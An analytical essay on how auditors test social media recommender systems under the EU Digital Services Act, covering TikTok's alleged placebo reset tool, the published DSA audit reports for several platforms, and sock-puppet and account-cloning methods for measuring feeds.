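Auditors try to cover the whole audit period, so it is wrong to say they aim only for a snapshot. The EU rules require samples that represent the whole period, and the wholesaler's auditor would draw payments from every month. KPMG clearly had the same aim when it audited TikTok for the period from August 2023 to June 2024. It reported that it could not determine whether users' choices had properly altered the recommendations "throughout the entire Evaluation Period", because it could not get enough evidence on all the changes to the system.

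The weak step is generalizing from the tests. Suppose an auditor tries a platform's non-profiled feed once a quarter and it works all four times. To conclude that it worked all year and for everyone, the auditor has to assume that it behaved the same way between tests and that it behaved the same way for other users. For payment software, a log of program changes supports the first assumption, and the fact that the software applies one rule to every payment supports the second. A recommender's change log might show only that engineers approved each retraining, which is evidence of an orderly process but not of what the retrained model did to anyone's feed.

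Suppose a faulty update lets personal data into the non-profiled feed for three weeks, starting at a random time. If tests are 13 weeks apart, the chance that one falls within those three weeks is 3/13, or 23%. Monthly tests raise it to about 69%.

Suppose the wholesaler's second approval fails completely for three weeks. If payments are spread evenly over the year, about 5.8% of them lack that approval. An auditor who draws 59 of the year's payments at random the following January has a 97% chance of finding at least one that lacks it. Even though this auditor starts after the year has ended, the sample covers the year far better than the work of the auditor who tests the live feed four times.

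The ledger preserves every payment, so the auditor can go back to any week. A live test of a feed covers only the day of the test, but a platform's logs may preserve what it showed to whom. TikTok's staff could still reconstruct the boy's last two weeks of viewing in March 2023. So Solarova and colleagues probably go too far when they call the limit insurmountable. An auditor could sample logged feeds much as accountants sample payments, if the platform keeps the logs long enough and hands over complete ones. Like a quarterly check, an algorithmic audit that runs test accounts for a single week misses what happens between checks, so it needs the same kind of repetition.

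### A control can be visible and have no effect

TikTok's Algo Refresh tool resets recommendations for users who want to escape unwanted or potentially harmful videos. New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including children and teenagers, a version that left their feeds unchanged, although they believed they had activated the tool. In these "ghost" or placebo tests, TikTok allegedly compared them with users of the working version to study time spent on the app and advertising revenue. Novak Jones (2026) reported the claims in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, after a judge unsealed them in October.

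The complaint quotes an internal chat in which a product manager for digital wellbeing objected to the plan. The manager wrote that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". If the quotation is accurate, it shows that staff discussed such a test and that at least one employee thought it might mislead users. The complaint's claims that the company then ran the test, and about whom it tested and why, remain allegations. TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims in court, and answered questions about the tests with the same general statement about trying out new features.

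These allegations are more serious than the holdout case because, in the alleged placebo tests, people asked for help with their feeds and received a button that did nothing. The users in the 2021 experiment hadn't asked for the feature they didn't get, and probably didn't know it existed.

A placebo of this kind would pass most of a compliance auditor's checks. The button is in the menu and responds when pressed. The specification describes a real reset, and the code performs one for users outside the placebo group. Employees who have never heard of the test would honestly tell the auditor that the tool works. In the accountants' terms, the control's design is sound, but its operation fails for the users the company has selected. To detect the placebo, the auditor has to compare the recommendations that an account in the placebo group receives before and after a reset.

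New York also alleges that the working version had only a temporary effect, although TikTok told users it would reset their recommendations. A comparison made on the same afternoon would not show whether the effect lasted, either.

An independent experiment suggests that timing matters for such controls. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button, which users can reach only by opening the share menu or holding a finger on the video. Each automated account first watched videos on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting). Over the next 200 videos, some accounts marked videos on that topic as "Not Interested" and others skipped them. Both actions reduced how much of the topic appeared in the feed, and the button usually reduced it more.

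Some of the accounts then stopped signalling disinterest and started watching the topic again. In many cases the topic dominated their feeds again, though less often with betting than with cooking or fitness. An auditor who compared the feed just before and just after pressing the button would have correctly recorded a success for those few hundred videos.

People could disagree about whether the topic's return is a fault. The accounts watched the videos, and a recommender could reasonably treat that as renewed interest. But someone trying to stop gambling would probably want an earlier "Not Interested" to outweigh a later lapse. An auditor can't settle this by testing, so the audit criteria have to specify beforehand how long a user's choice should last and what may override it.

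Platforms also offer explanations of their recommendations, but these may not be reliable evidence of how the system works. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked the reasons that TikTok gave its users for individual videos. They ran automated accounts, so they knew what each one had done. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, although that account had never commented on anything.

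An auditor could have found this in minutes. If each video independently has a 34% chance of carrying the false reason, checking five videos gives an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. But the auditor has to compare the explanation with the account's history. An auditor who checked only whether an explanation was present and in plain language would pass every one of these explanations.

The comparison can prove an explanation false but not true, because a reason that fits the account's behaviour may still have played no part in the ranking. Mousavi and colleagues also found that every explanation included generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, which no user's history could contradict. TikTok's explanations are therefore weak evidence about its recommender, even when they sound plausible. By the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper, the explanations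 were no longer accessible.

### Harm can lie in the sequence

Content rules usually apply to single items. A moderator decides whether a video breaks a rule, then removes it or leaves it up. An auditor can check this work as accountants check payments, by drawing a sample of videos and repeating the decisions. TikTok's 2021 feature instead addressed the harm from watching many videos that are each acceptable on their own.

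The internal review of the boy's account found that he saw 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. According to Stanciuc's summary, 73% dealt with themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles without breaking TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke the rules. Reddick specifies that these violated the rules on normalising suicide or self-harm.

Checking the videos one at a time would have exposed part of the problem. With a violation rate near 10%, a random sample of 59 videos from his feed would almost certainly have contained at least one violation. But if moderators had removed every video that broke a rule and TikTok had not replaced them, about 81% of the remaining feed would still have dealt with sadness or personal struggles, and an auditor could have approved every video in it.

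A sample drawn from the whole platform would reveal even less, because it mixes the feeds together. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a feed with 73% sad videos, and everyone else's feed has 5%. If they all watch the same number of videos, the share across the platform is 5.07%. No auditor would notice the extra 0.07 percentage points, and a larger sample would only estimate the same average more precisely.

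The auditor therefore needs a criterion that applies to a list of videos and is precise enough for two auditors to reach the same result. "Feeds should be diverse" is too vague. Auditors could use logs to check that "in any hour of viewing, no more than a fifth of the videos shown to a minor concern dieting," although they would still have to agree on which videos concern dieting. The limit is hourly because a feed could meet a weekly limit and still show a teenager forty diet videos in a row.

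The auditor also has to sample users instead of videos. If one user in 1,000 has such a feed, the auditor needs the complete feeds of 2,995 randomly chosen users for a 95% chance of including at least one such feed.

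## What the published audits of large platforms tested

Platforms have to publish their audit reports, though they may black out confidential passages, so outsiders can read how auditors dealt with these problems. Nineteen very large services published a first round at the end of 2024, and 23 published a second in late 2025. The third round was still coming out in early December 2026. The accounting firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte wrote 17 of the first 19 reports, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

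### One rule, several kinds of test

Solarova and colleagues compared four first-round reports, about 180 pages in all: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. They picked three sets of rules that are hard to check from documents alone. Platforms must let users control the recommender (Articles 27(3) and 38), must not show minors advertising based on profiling (Article 28(2)), and must not use sensitive data, such as a person's health or political opinions, to target advertising (Article 26(3)). Two of the researchers read every report independently. For each of the 12 combinations of platform and rule set, the team then recorded how the auditor had checked compliance, what evidence it cited, which limits it admitted and what it concluded.

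EY tested YouTube's recommender controls by comparing recommendations before and after a change to the options, and concluded that the options influenced the recommender's main parameters. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the option existed and that users could easily reach and change it. KPMG could not confirm that TikTok's controls had worked throughout the audit period.

EY tested what YouTube's recommender did, but for Meta it tested what the interface offered. It carried out both tests in the same year under the same law, so the difference in what it tested can't come from a difference between firms. Even the YouTube test has a weakness, because EY did not publish how much the recommendations changed. A barely noticeable effect might have been enough to pass.

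KPMG seems to have gone further than its conclusion suggests and seen TikTok's controls work when it tested them. *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, a commentary from Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, quotes KPMG as having determined that TikTok's options "did appropriately alter the performance" of the recommenders. Solarova and colleagues point out that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted limits of this kind, while EY passed YouTube and Meta despite similar difficulties. A ranking of the platforms by these results would therefore partly reflect how cautious their auditors were.

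The tests of the other two rules varied in the same way. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave neither a method nor an error rate. For Meta, it accepted that the platform knows a user's age "with reasonable certainty" if the user has stated it, so a 14-year-old who enters an adult's birth year counts as an adult. On sensitive data, EY relied on YouTube's list of permitted targeting options and on a contract that makes Meta's advertisers responsible for the data they use. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords. None of these checks would catch an advertiser who reached people with diabetes by targeting users interested in sugar-free recipes.

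The study has limits, most of which its authors state. They read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain the methods that seem to be missing. They could not check whether the auditors did what they said they did. They covered only the first round and called their four reports the complete set for major social media platforms, but Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, counts eight such platforms in that round, including X, whose audit was the most critical of all.

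The Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary covers some of the missing platforms and shows the same split between auditors who looked at outputs and those who looked at documents.

| Service and auditor | What the auditor reported doing about recommender controls |
|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared results before and after changing options, and before and after turning profiling off; inspected code and documentation |
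| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach |
| Pinterest (EY) | Inspected code and model documentation to confirm that opting out of profiling affects the recommender's parameters |
| Snapchat (EY) | Inspected the live code behind the preference setting; checked that staff had followed the company's own procedures for a sample of systems |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Walked through the controls and found that they altered the recommendations, but could not confirm this for the whole period |
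| X (FTI Consulting) | Reviewed public and internal documents; cut back its planned tests of the non-profiled option because the necessary experts were unavailable |

### Whose definition counts

The choice of test depends heavily on what the auditor thinks the law requires. EY's Facebook report reprints the text of each article as the audit criterion and adds Meta's own definition where Meta has one. EY's contract with Meta rules out "opinions of legal interpretation" by EY. Holznagel had expected the reports to explain the legal requirements as a lawyer would, for instance by stating how often a user must post illegal content before the platform has to suspend the account. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook report where EY gave its own interpretation of the law or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

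The definitions disclosed in the audits are informative. Facebook takes "timely" handling of a complaint to mean within 72 hours. It considers that a user posts illegal content "frequently" after seven infringements in a year, and then blocks the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Before the audits, outsiders could not have known that the threshold was so generous to repeat offenders.

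For recommenders, the definitions vary so much that the results are hard to compare. Article 27 requires controls to be "directly and easily accessible". Facebook interprets this as "intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points", while Pinterest counts the clicks needed to reach them. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, defines "easily accessible" as "available to all users". A setting six menus deep would meet that definition, although Snap separately requires the option to be visible. TikTok blacked out its definition, and the reports on YouTube and X include none.

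TikTok defines a recommender's "main parameters" as "broad categories of signals". If "user interactions" is one such category, TikTok could quadruple the weight it gives to shares, greatly changing everyone's feed, and its published explanation would still be correct. An auditor who accepts the definition has no reason to ask about the weights.

Holznagel's best example of an audit missing a problem is Facebook's feed without profiling. Campaign groups had complained that the choice of this feed was "non-sticky", meaning that it did not last and users had to make it again. EY took six steps to check Facebook's compliance with Article 38, including checking whether the option existed, but did not mention this problem. Its criteria did not require the choice to persist. A tester who selected the feed, left the app and came back later would probably have noticed the problem.

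Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has since announced that it will examine whether the Facebook and Instagram interfaces steer users away from the non-profiled feed through deception or manipulation (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*). This would breach Article 25(1) of the DSA, which bans manipulative design.

Auditors can reasonably defend their restraint. EY noted in its Facebook report that many obligations needed the platform's own "legal determination, benchmark and/or definition of ambiguous terms". Under the EU's audit rules, auditors start from the platform's benchmarks, and there is no agreed measure of how strongly a control should affect a feed. An accounting firm that invented its own measure could fail a platform for breaking a rule that no court or regulator had stated.

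Holznagel replies that the rules let auditors use a platform's metrics but not its interpretation of the law, because otherwise they would be assessing compliance with the company's own reading of the DSA. He accepts that audits would become more subjective if auditors interpreted the law themselves, and compares this to lower courts disagreeing until a higher court settles the matter. FTI Consulting's first-round audit of X offers some support for his view. To judge whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language, FTI ran readability tests and disclosed its benchmark.

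Readability is an easy case because ready-made tests exist. But an auditor can also state its own criterion without an agreed metric, such as "the choice remains in force until the user changes it", and let the platform and the Commission dispute it. Holznagel has the better argument on this point, because readers can learn what the auditor checked from a disputed criterion but not from a reprinted article.

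### What auditors declined to judge

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both sets included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the general duty to protect minors. The firms said this was because the European Commission was already investigating.

Leaving out obligations without a conclusion can make a platform's results look better. Meta announced full compliance with over 90% of 54 sub-articles and said that five needed adjustments, as MSPoweruser reported in *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles*. That leaves 49 with full compliance, so the 54 can't include the 14 obligations without a conclusion. Including those 14 for Facebook lowers the share with full compliance to 49 out of 68, or 72%.

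The firms were following the position of the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte. According to Albert's summary of its position paper, the group advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating. The Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to say when they lack enough evidence, and critics who complain about overconfident audits have little reason to object to that principle.

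The principle fits KPMG's problem with TikTok's controls, where the firm lacked evidence about the system. It fits investigations less well. EY wrote that Meta "cooperated fully" with its requests, so it had access to the company's records and staff. Someone outside the audit, such as a regulator, a whistleblower or a former employee, may always hold contrary evidence, and auditors still give opinions. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip an obligation because of an investigation, and argues that the investigation should instead count as grounds for the "reasonable doubts" that trigger tests. Albert suspects that the firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He also notes that the Commission has not formally objected to the practice.

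An auditor could have run the tests, published the results and still declined to give an opinion. The Commission and the public would then have had the evidence, and the auditor would not have had to predict the outcome of the case.

In the first audit of TikTok, in 2024, KPMG gave no conclusion on the central question of whether the company's risk assessment was adequate. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm that its infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommender could do to users, as SCL reported in *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* (2026).

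Where auditors reached conclusions on systemic risks, they mostly checked procedures. EY inspected YouTube's "scoring criteria, thresholds, and rationale" for each risk, but its wording does not suggest that it questioned the criteria or assessed the risks itself. The three firms that audited AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature's likely impact is critical enough to require a risk assessment before launch. Albert observes that the firms could have asked whether a particular launch should have had such an assessment, but then they would have had to decide what counts as critical.

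EY's YouTube report also includes a general disclaimer that EY gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may not work as intended and may introduce the biases of their programmers. KPMG's TikTok report and Deloitte's LinkedIn report contain similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since a suspicion that an algorithm does not work as intended is a reason to examine it.

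EY may have meant only that it was judging compliance with particular articles, not the quality of the whole recommender, just as an auditor who confirms that a company paid its taxes doesn't guarantee the tax software. But some of those articles are about how the recommender operates. EY concluded that YouTube's controls influence what users see, and it is unclear how far readers can rely on that conclusion without any assurance about how the system operates.

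### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, departed from the coalition's approach by giving conclusions on X's systemic-risk duties even though the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over those risks. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on them. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommenders, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it.

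FTI also criticised X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which the platform leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. X had presented the policy purely as a way to reduce risk. FTI expected X to also consider that leaving the posts up might create risk.

These criticisms mainly concerned X's paperwork and reasoning. FTI had to reduce its planned tests of the recommender, so even the toughest report of the round contains little evidence about what X's feeds did.

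X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's open investigation and the chance that the Commission might interpret the law differently. For the second round it hired BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025 and 75 requirements:

- For 51, BDO gave a positive conclusion, with or without comments.
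- For 14, X reported that no relevant case had occurred, so BDO assessed only the design of the process.
- It did not test the remaining 10, because the Commission was investigating them.

One of the 14 is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X had no such case in ten months, which is surprising for a platform of its size and may reflect its definition of "frequently" more than its users' conduct. The ten untested requirements included the rules on manipulative design and on public advertising archives. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for misleading users with its verification badges and for defects in its advertising archive.

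BDO gave X a negative overall opinion, although none of its individual conclusions were negative. The only reason was that the Commission's investigation kept BDO from testing ten requirements. BDO said the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". The auditor of Facebook and Instagram left similar gaps but gave no overall opinion.

Albert sees X's change of auditor as a possible sign of audit capture, where auditors come to depend on the companies they check. X could predict that BDO would stay silent on the matters FTI had criticised, but other explanations are possible. AliExpress also changed auditors that year, although its previous auditor, KPMG, had given no conclusion on its main systemic-risk duties. Companies don't always change auditors after a bad report. Pornhub used FTI for two consecutive rounds, and FTI found it non-compliant in both.

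The incentive exists even if X had other reasons, because a platform chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Under the DSA, the auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, serve for more than ten consecutive years, or accept a fee that depends on the result. A platform can still replace a critical auditor. The auditor also examines compliance with these safeguards, so BDO assessed its own independence and gave a positive conclusion.

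Solarova and colleagues mention compulsory auditor rotation and publicly funded auditors as neglected alternatives. Rotation alone would not have helped in X's case, because it would have given X an acceptable reason to drop FTI. Having a regulator assign the auditor would remove the problem more directly, but the regulator would have to find firms with enough expertise and no ties to the platform.

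### Whether testing deepened in later rounds

The results for recommenders look much better in the second round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports and finds no negative conclusions on Articles 27 and 38. A year earlier, 13% to 25% of conclusions, depending on the paragraph, had been negative. KPMG is TikTok's auditor, so it is partly assessing its own profession's work, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

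The auditors may not have learned more about the feeds. KPMG attributes the earlier negative conclusions on Article 27 to insufficient controls, and reports that platforms now disclose their main parameters. Platforms could address the remaining criticisms, which concern vague explanations of how parameters are weighted and weaknesses in general IT controls, without changing any recommendations.

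KPMG also found that no platform's controls over its recommender were mature enough for auditors to rely on them alone. Auditors therefore did at least some "substantive" testing, which means checking compliance directly. For a duty to explain the recommender, a substantive test can consist of reading the explanation, without testing the algorithm. KPMG does not say how many auditors compared feeds before and after a change of settings.

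BDO's audit of X shows that an auditor can reach a positive conclusion with little testing. To check that users could choose between recommenders, BDO asked staff, read the public documentation, inspected the platform and confirmed that the home page has a "For You" tab and a "Following" tab. To check the option without profiling, it again asked staff and then inspected two items whose names X blacked out. It did not report comparing the feeds, and the tabs don't show whether the "Following" feed uses personal data.

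One sentence in that report describes an inspection of X's controls in the same words EY used for Facebook a year earlier, with "the X platform" in place of "the Facebook service". Apart from the name, it contains no detail that applies to only one of the two platforms. Shared templates are normal in auditing, so the match doesn't prove that BDO skipped the work.

In its 2024 audit of X, FTI warned that the reasons for a parameter's importance "may not be static or continuous" because of the kind of models X used. In its 2025 audit, BDO found that X's public explanation of those reasons met the requirement, but did not say whether the explanation had stayed accurate as the models changed.

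There are only partial answers for the other three companies. TikTok, Meta and Google all kept their auditors. Since no service received a negative conclusion on recommender controls in 2025, KPMG must have become more satisfied with TikTok's, but it does not explain in its benchmark whether it found a way to follow every change to the system. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to EY's recommendations on how the company explains its recommenders and on its risk assessments. The first of these again concerns the explanation and not the feed. Meta's results remained incomplete because of the Commission's investigations. Overall, platforms seem to have improved their documentation, but there is little public sign that their auditors tested recommenders more thoroughly.

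The 2026 round has a wider scope. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in the journal Compact, KPMG staff expected it to add a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. They also expected platforms to use the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as benchmarks, which auditors could challenge. The guidelines cover recommender systems and default settings, among other things. They aren't binding, but they give auditors a standard that the platform did not write. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies compared their child protection with the guidelines in their 2026 risk assessments.

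### Where auditors found breaches

Auditors were far more willing to fail platforms on matters that leave a clear record. Under Article 16(5), a platform must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. In the 2025 round, 43% of audit reports contained a negative conclusion on this duty, up from 15% the year before. Auditors also found that platforms answered complaints late and did not give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", the organisations entitled to it.

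Each notice has a date, a decision and a reply, so auditors can sample notices the way they sample payments, if they check enough of them. In the first round of audits, EY reported checking Facebook's automatic confirmation of notices by inspecting "a submission". Holznagel would have preferred auditors to send in a substantial number of notices and watch what happened, as testers had done under an earlier German law.

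Some of these findings led to improvements, or at least to better results in the second round. The share of negative conclusions fell from roughly 63% to 19% for platforms' public advertising archives, and from 26% to 5% for the duty to give users reasons for removing their content. KPMG cautions that there is still little evidence that the fixes for notices will last.

Because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, 19 of the 23 services failed in 2025, even though 79% of the individual conclusions were positive. Wikipedia, the only service with no negative conclusions in the first round, had the highest share of them in 2025, though most people would not consider it the most dangerous platform.

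Auditors occasionally judged a platform's design as well. In 2025 one auditor gave a platform a negative conclusion under the ban on manipulative interfaces because it used infinite scroll and time-limited offers. FTI went further with Pornhub, which refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger the privacy of its adult users. FTI rejected the argument and in 2026 found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, as Scott and Jahangir report. FTI could reach that conclusion without measuring a feed, because anyone who visits the site can see whether it checks their age. But it had to decide for itself what the law requires, which EY's contract with Meta had barred EY from doing.

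## Testing a recommender with controlled accounts

To test whether a recommender takes the user's age into account, an auditor can create controlled accounts, or sock puppets, that state different ages. The accounts all follow the same set script, and the auditor compares what they receive, since a single feed cannot show whether age made a difference.

The auditor first turns a legal or social question into one that can be answered by counting. The auditor then defines the user profiles, gives each account a viewing history and scripts its further behaviour. While the accounts run, software records every item in their feeds. Afterwards the auditor labels the items by topic or type and compares the groups of accounts. Errors introduced at any of these steps can be mistaken for findings.

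### From a question to a number

"Does TikTok favour one political party?" is too vague to test. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, narrowed it down. They asked whether accounts with a history of Republican videos received more videos favouring their own side than accounts with a Democratic history did. For each account they calculated a score:

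ideological score = R − D

R is the share of an account's recommended political videos that support Republicans or attack Democrats, and D is the share that support Democrats or attack Republicans. A feed with 60% Republican-aligned, 20% Democratic-aligned and 20% neutral political videos scores +0.4 (0.6 − 0.2). If the matching Democratic account scored −0.4, its feed would be equally one-sided, while a score of −0.1 would mean its feed leaned much less toward its own party.

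Ibrahim and colleagues registered their plan before analysing the data. An auditor who chooses among a dozen possible measures after seeing the results can usually find one that looks alarming. Registration makes later changes visible, though it doesn't prevent them. The team had planned to use only accounts that watched at least 500 recommended videos, but the accounts watched fewer than expected, so it lowered the threshold to 150 and reported the change.

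### Histories and scripts

From late April to early November 2024, the team created 21 new TikTok accounts every week, each on its own phone. Eighteen had a Democratic or Republican history and a location in New York, Texas or Georgia, with three accounts for each combination. The other three were neutral accounts in Georgia. All 21 stated an age between 22 and 24.

Each partisan account spent its first day watching up to 400 videos from eight channels that supported its party, one minute per video. After a 24-hour pause, it scrolled through the "For You" feed for the rest of the week. It watched each recommended video for up to ten seconds, whatever the subject, so the accounts' reactions during this stage could not have made their feeds differ.

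In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) used scripted accounts to measure how quickly TikTok picks up an interest and how far it then amplifies it. The accounts appeared to be in the United States and were interested in gaming, food or both. When a video matched its interests, an account liked it, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. It skipped all other videos after 5–10% of their length. These responses sustain the feedback loop, as a real enthusiast's would, but few enthusiasts follow the creator of every matching video they watch.

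The researchers recorded whether each video matched the account's interest and used a statistical method to find the point where matches became much more frequent. On average this happened after 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for accounts with both interests. In the version that EPJ Data Science published in 2026, the researchers reported that the shift typically began within the first 200 videos, which they had earlier equated with about an hour and a half of browsing. Over the full runs, 67% of the videos shown to gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to food accounts were about food. An auditor who stopped after 50 videos would often have concluded that the accounts' interests had no effect on TikTok's recommendations.

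The auditor also has to check that the platform registers what the accounts do. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* examined personal data obtained under the EU's data protection law after its audit, and found that the recommender may disregard explicit actions in some audit scenarios. If the platform doesn't register a scripted "like", an auditor may report that liking has no effect on the feed when the test actually failed.

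### What has to be equal

A fair comparison changes one thing and holds the rest constant. In the earlier formula, feed = f(M, H, G, C), the model (M) and the supply of videos (C) are roughly the same for accounts that run at the same time, and the script controls the history (H). The auditor cannot see or choose the experimental group (G), so the only option is to use enough accounts that the company's A/B tests affect both sides of the comparison about equally.

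| What to equalise | How it can distort the result | What auditors have done |
|---|---|---|
| Time | New videos and model updates change every feed | Ibrahim and colleagues compared accounts from the same week |
| Location | Platforms select content by country or region | They set each phone's GPS position and sent its traffic through their own servers in the chosen state |
| Device | Stored data can connect a new account with an old one | They reset every phone to factory settings after each week |
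| Starting feed | An early preference can grow | Kaplan and colleagues skipped the question about interests when they created accounts |
| Amount watched | Longer runs give the recommender more to learn from | Ibrahim and colleagues cut each pair of opposing accounts to the length of the shorter run |

Even careful auditors lose accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 runs, of which 323 met their criteria. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes how the team's Texas phones lost their internet connection in the summer, when nobody was available to fix it. A broken connection mostly reduces the amount of data collected. Suspensions are more worrying because if TikTok detects one kind of account more easily than another, the remaining accounts may no longer be comparable.

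An auditor can't always change one trait of an account without changing others. To make the political histories equivalent, the team matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes. But eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. The experiment therefore compares two collections of channels, and its results apply to the two parties only as far as those channels represent them. An age comparison is cleaner, because the auditor can change the date of birth and nothing else.

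With that reservation, the results were lopsided. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. Much of this opposing content was hostile. Democratic accounts saw videos attacking their own party 14.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts.

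The greater popularity of Republican videos is unlikely to explain the skew. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models in which public measures such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts determined the recommendations, and the actual skew was substantially larger than the models predicted. TikTok also has data that outsiders lack, such as how long people watch each video. The team calculated that the Republican lead in its combined engagement measures would have to be 9.4 times as large to account for the skew. However, the experiment can't distinguish a rule inside the recommender from a difference in the supply of videos, as the researchers acknowledge.

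### The noise floor

Two accounts that an auditor treats identically can receive very different feeds. On 16 July 2024, Baumann and colleagues started two accounts with the same script, which told them to engage with every video about gaming or food. Over the following week, 79% of the videos on one account were about gaming and 1% were about food. On the other, 0.6% were about gaming and 81% were about food. A few early videos probably shifted each account toward one topic, and the feedback loop then amplified the difference. If the researchers had given the two accounts different ages, this difference would have looked like strong evidence of age discrimination.

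An auditor needs at least two accounts per condition to measure the noise floor, which is the difference between the feeds of identically treated accounts. Baumann and colleagues started two accounts per interest in each of seven rounds, so their published figures allow an estimate. Two gaming accounts from the same round differed in their share of gaming videos by 6.5 percentage points on average and 15 at most. For food accounts, the share of food videos differed by 12 points on average and 24 at most. A five-point difference between one minor's account and one adult's would therefore not show that the recommender treats minors and adults differently.

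Their figures also show why groups have to run at the same time. On average, 60% of the videos shown to the six gaming accounts that started in June were about gaming, compared with 86% for the eight that started in July or August. Someone who tested minors in June and adults in July could have mistaken that 26-point difference for an effect of age.

Longer runs don't solve the problem. If a food account's roughly 2,600 videos were independent draws, the account's share would have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The actual standard deviation between accounts from the same round was about ten points. The auditor therefore has to base the sample size on the number of accounts rather than videos, as Ibrahim and colleagues in effect did by clustering their standard errors by account and week. With a standard deviation of ten points, a comparison of two groups of ten accounts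 has a 95% margin of error of about nine points. With 100 accounts in each group, the margin falls to about three points.

### Cloned accounts

Marta can't both press "Not Interested" and leave it alone, so she can't compare the two feeds that would follow. Comparing her feed before and after pressing it is a poor substitute, because the feed would have changed anyway.

Kaplan and colleagues cloned accounts on TikTok's mobile app. They let one account build up a viewing history and recorded the messages its app sent to TikTok. Then they rewrote these messages to appear to come from a new account and sent them again. The hardest part was passing a security check, since TikTok rejects messages without a valid signature. The researchers made the app itself sign the rewritten messages. TikTok's recommender then treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos, although it hadn't played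 any of them.

The researchers checked the method by cloning an account with a cooking history four times. They then inspected the next 200 videos in each account's feed, using a hidden function they had found in the app. It delivers upcoming videos without reporting whether anyone watched them, so the inspection didn't influence the feed. The original and its clones all had far more cooking videos than three fresh accounts, with no statistically significant difference among the five. This is good evidence that the history carried over, but it doesn't show that the five feeds were equally personalised. If 40% of 200 videos are about cooking, the 99% margin of error is nine percentage points in either direction, so sizeable differences could have gone undetected.

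Cloning accounts let the researchers test how different behavior affected the feeds of accounts with the same history. Two clones of a cooking account kept watching cooking videos, two began to skip them, and two marked them as "Not Interested". Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that used the "Not Interested" button.

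The clones that kept watching cooking videos are essential to this design because such videos became less frequent even for them. In the study's initial phase, cooking videos made up 44.5% of the first 200 videos shown to one account. If the clones started from a similar level, a before-and-after comparison of those that skipped cooking videos would show a fall of 28.5 points. Comparing them with the clones that kept watching gives an effect of 14.5 points, about half as much.

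The researchers used the same twin comparison to test whether an unwanted topic returns. In all five cooking runs, four of five fitness runs and two of five betting runs, the account that went back to watching the topic received significantly more of it than the twin that kept skipping it. Comparing the twins rules out the explanation that cooking videos had merely become more common on TikTok that day.

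Cloning reproduces what an account watched in its feed but not what it searched for, and TikTok may place two clones in different A/B tests. Cloning therefore reduces the noise floor without removing it, so each treatment still needs several accounts.

### Errors in the labels

People can't label hundreds of thousands of videos by hand, so auditors use language models. These make two kinds of mistake. Let p be the true share of cooking videos in a feed, r the proportion of them that the model recognises, and f the proportion of other videos that it wrongly labels as cooking. The measured share is then

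m = r × p + f × (1 − p)

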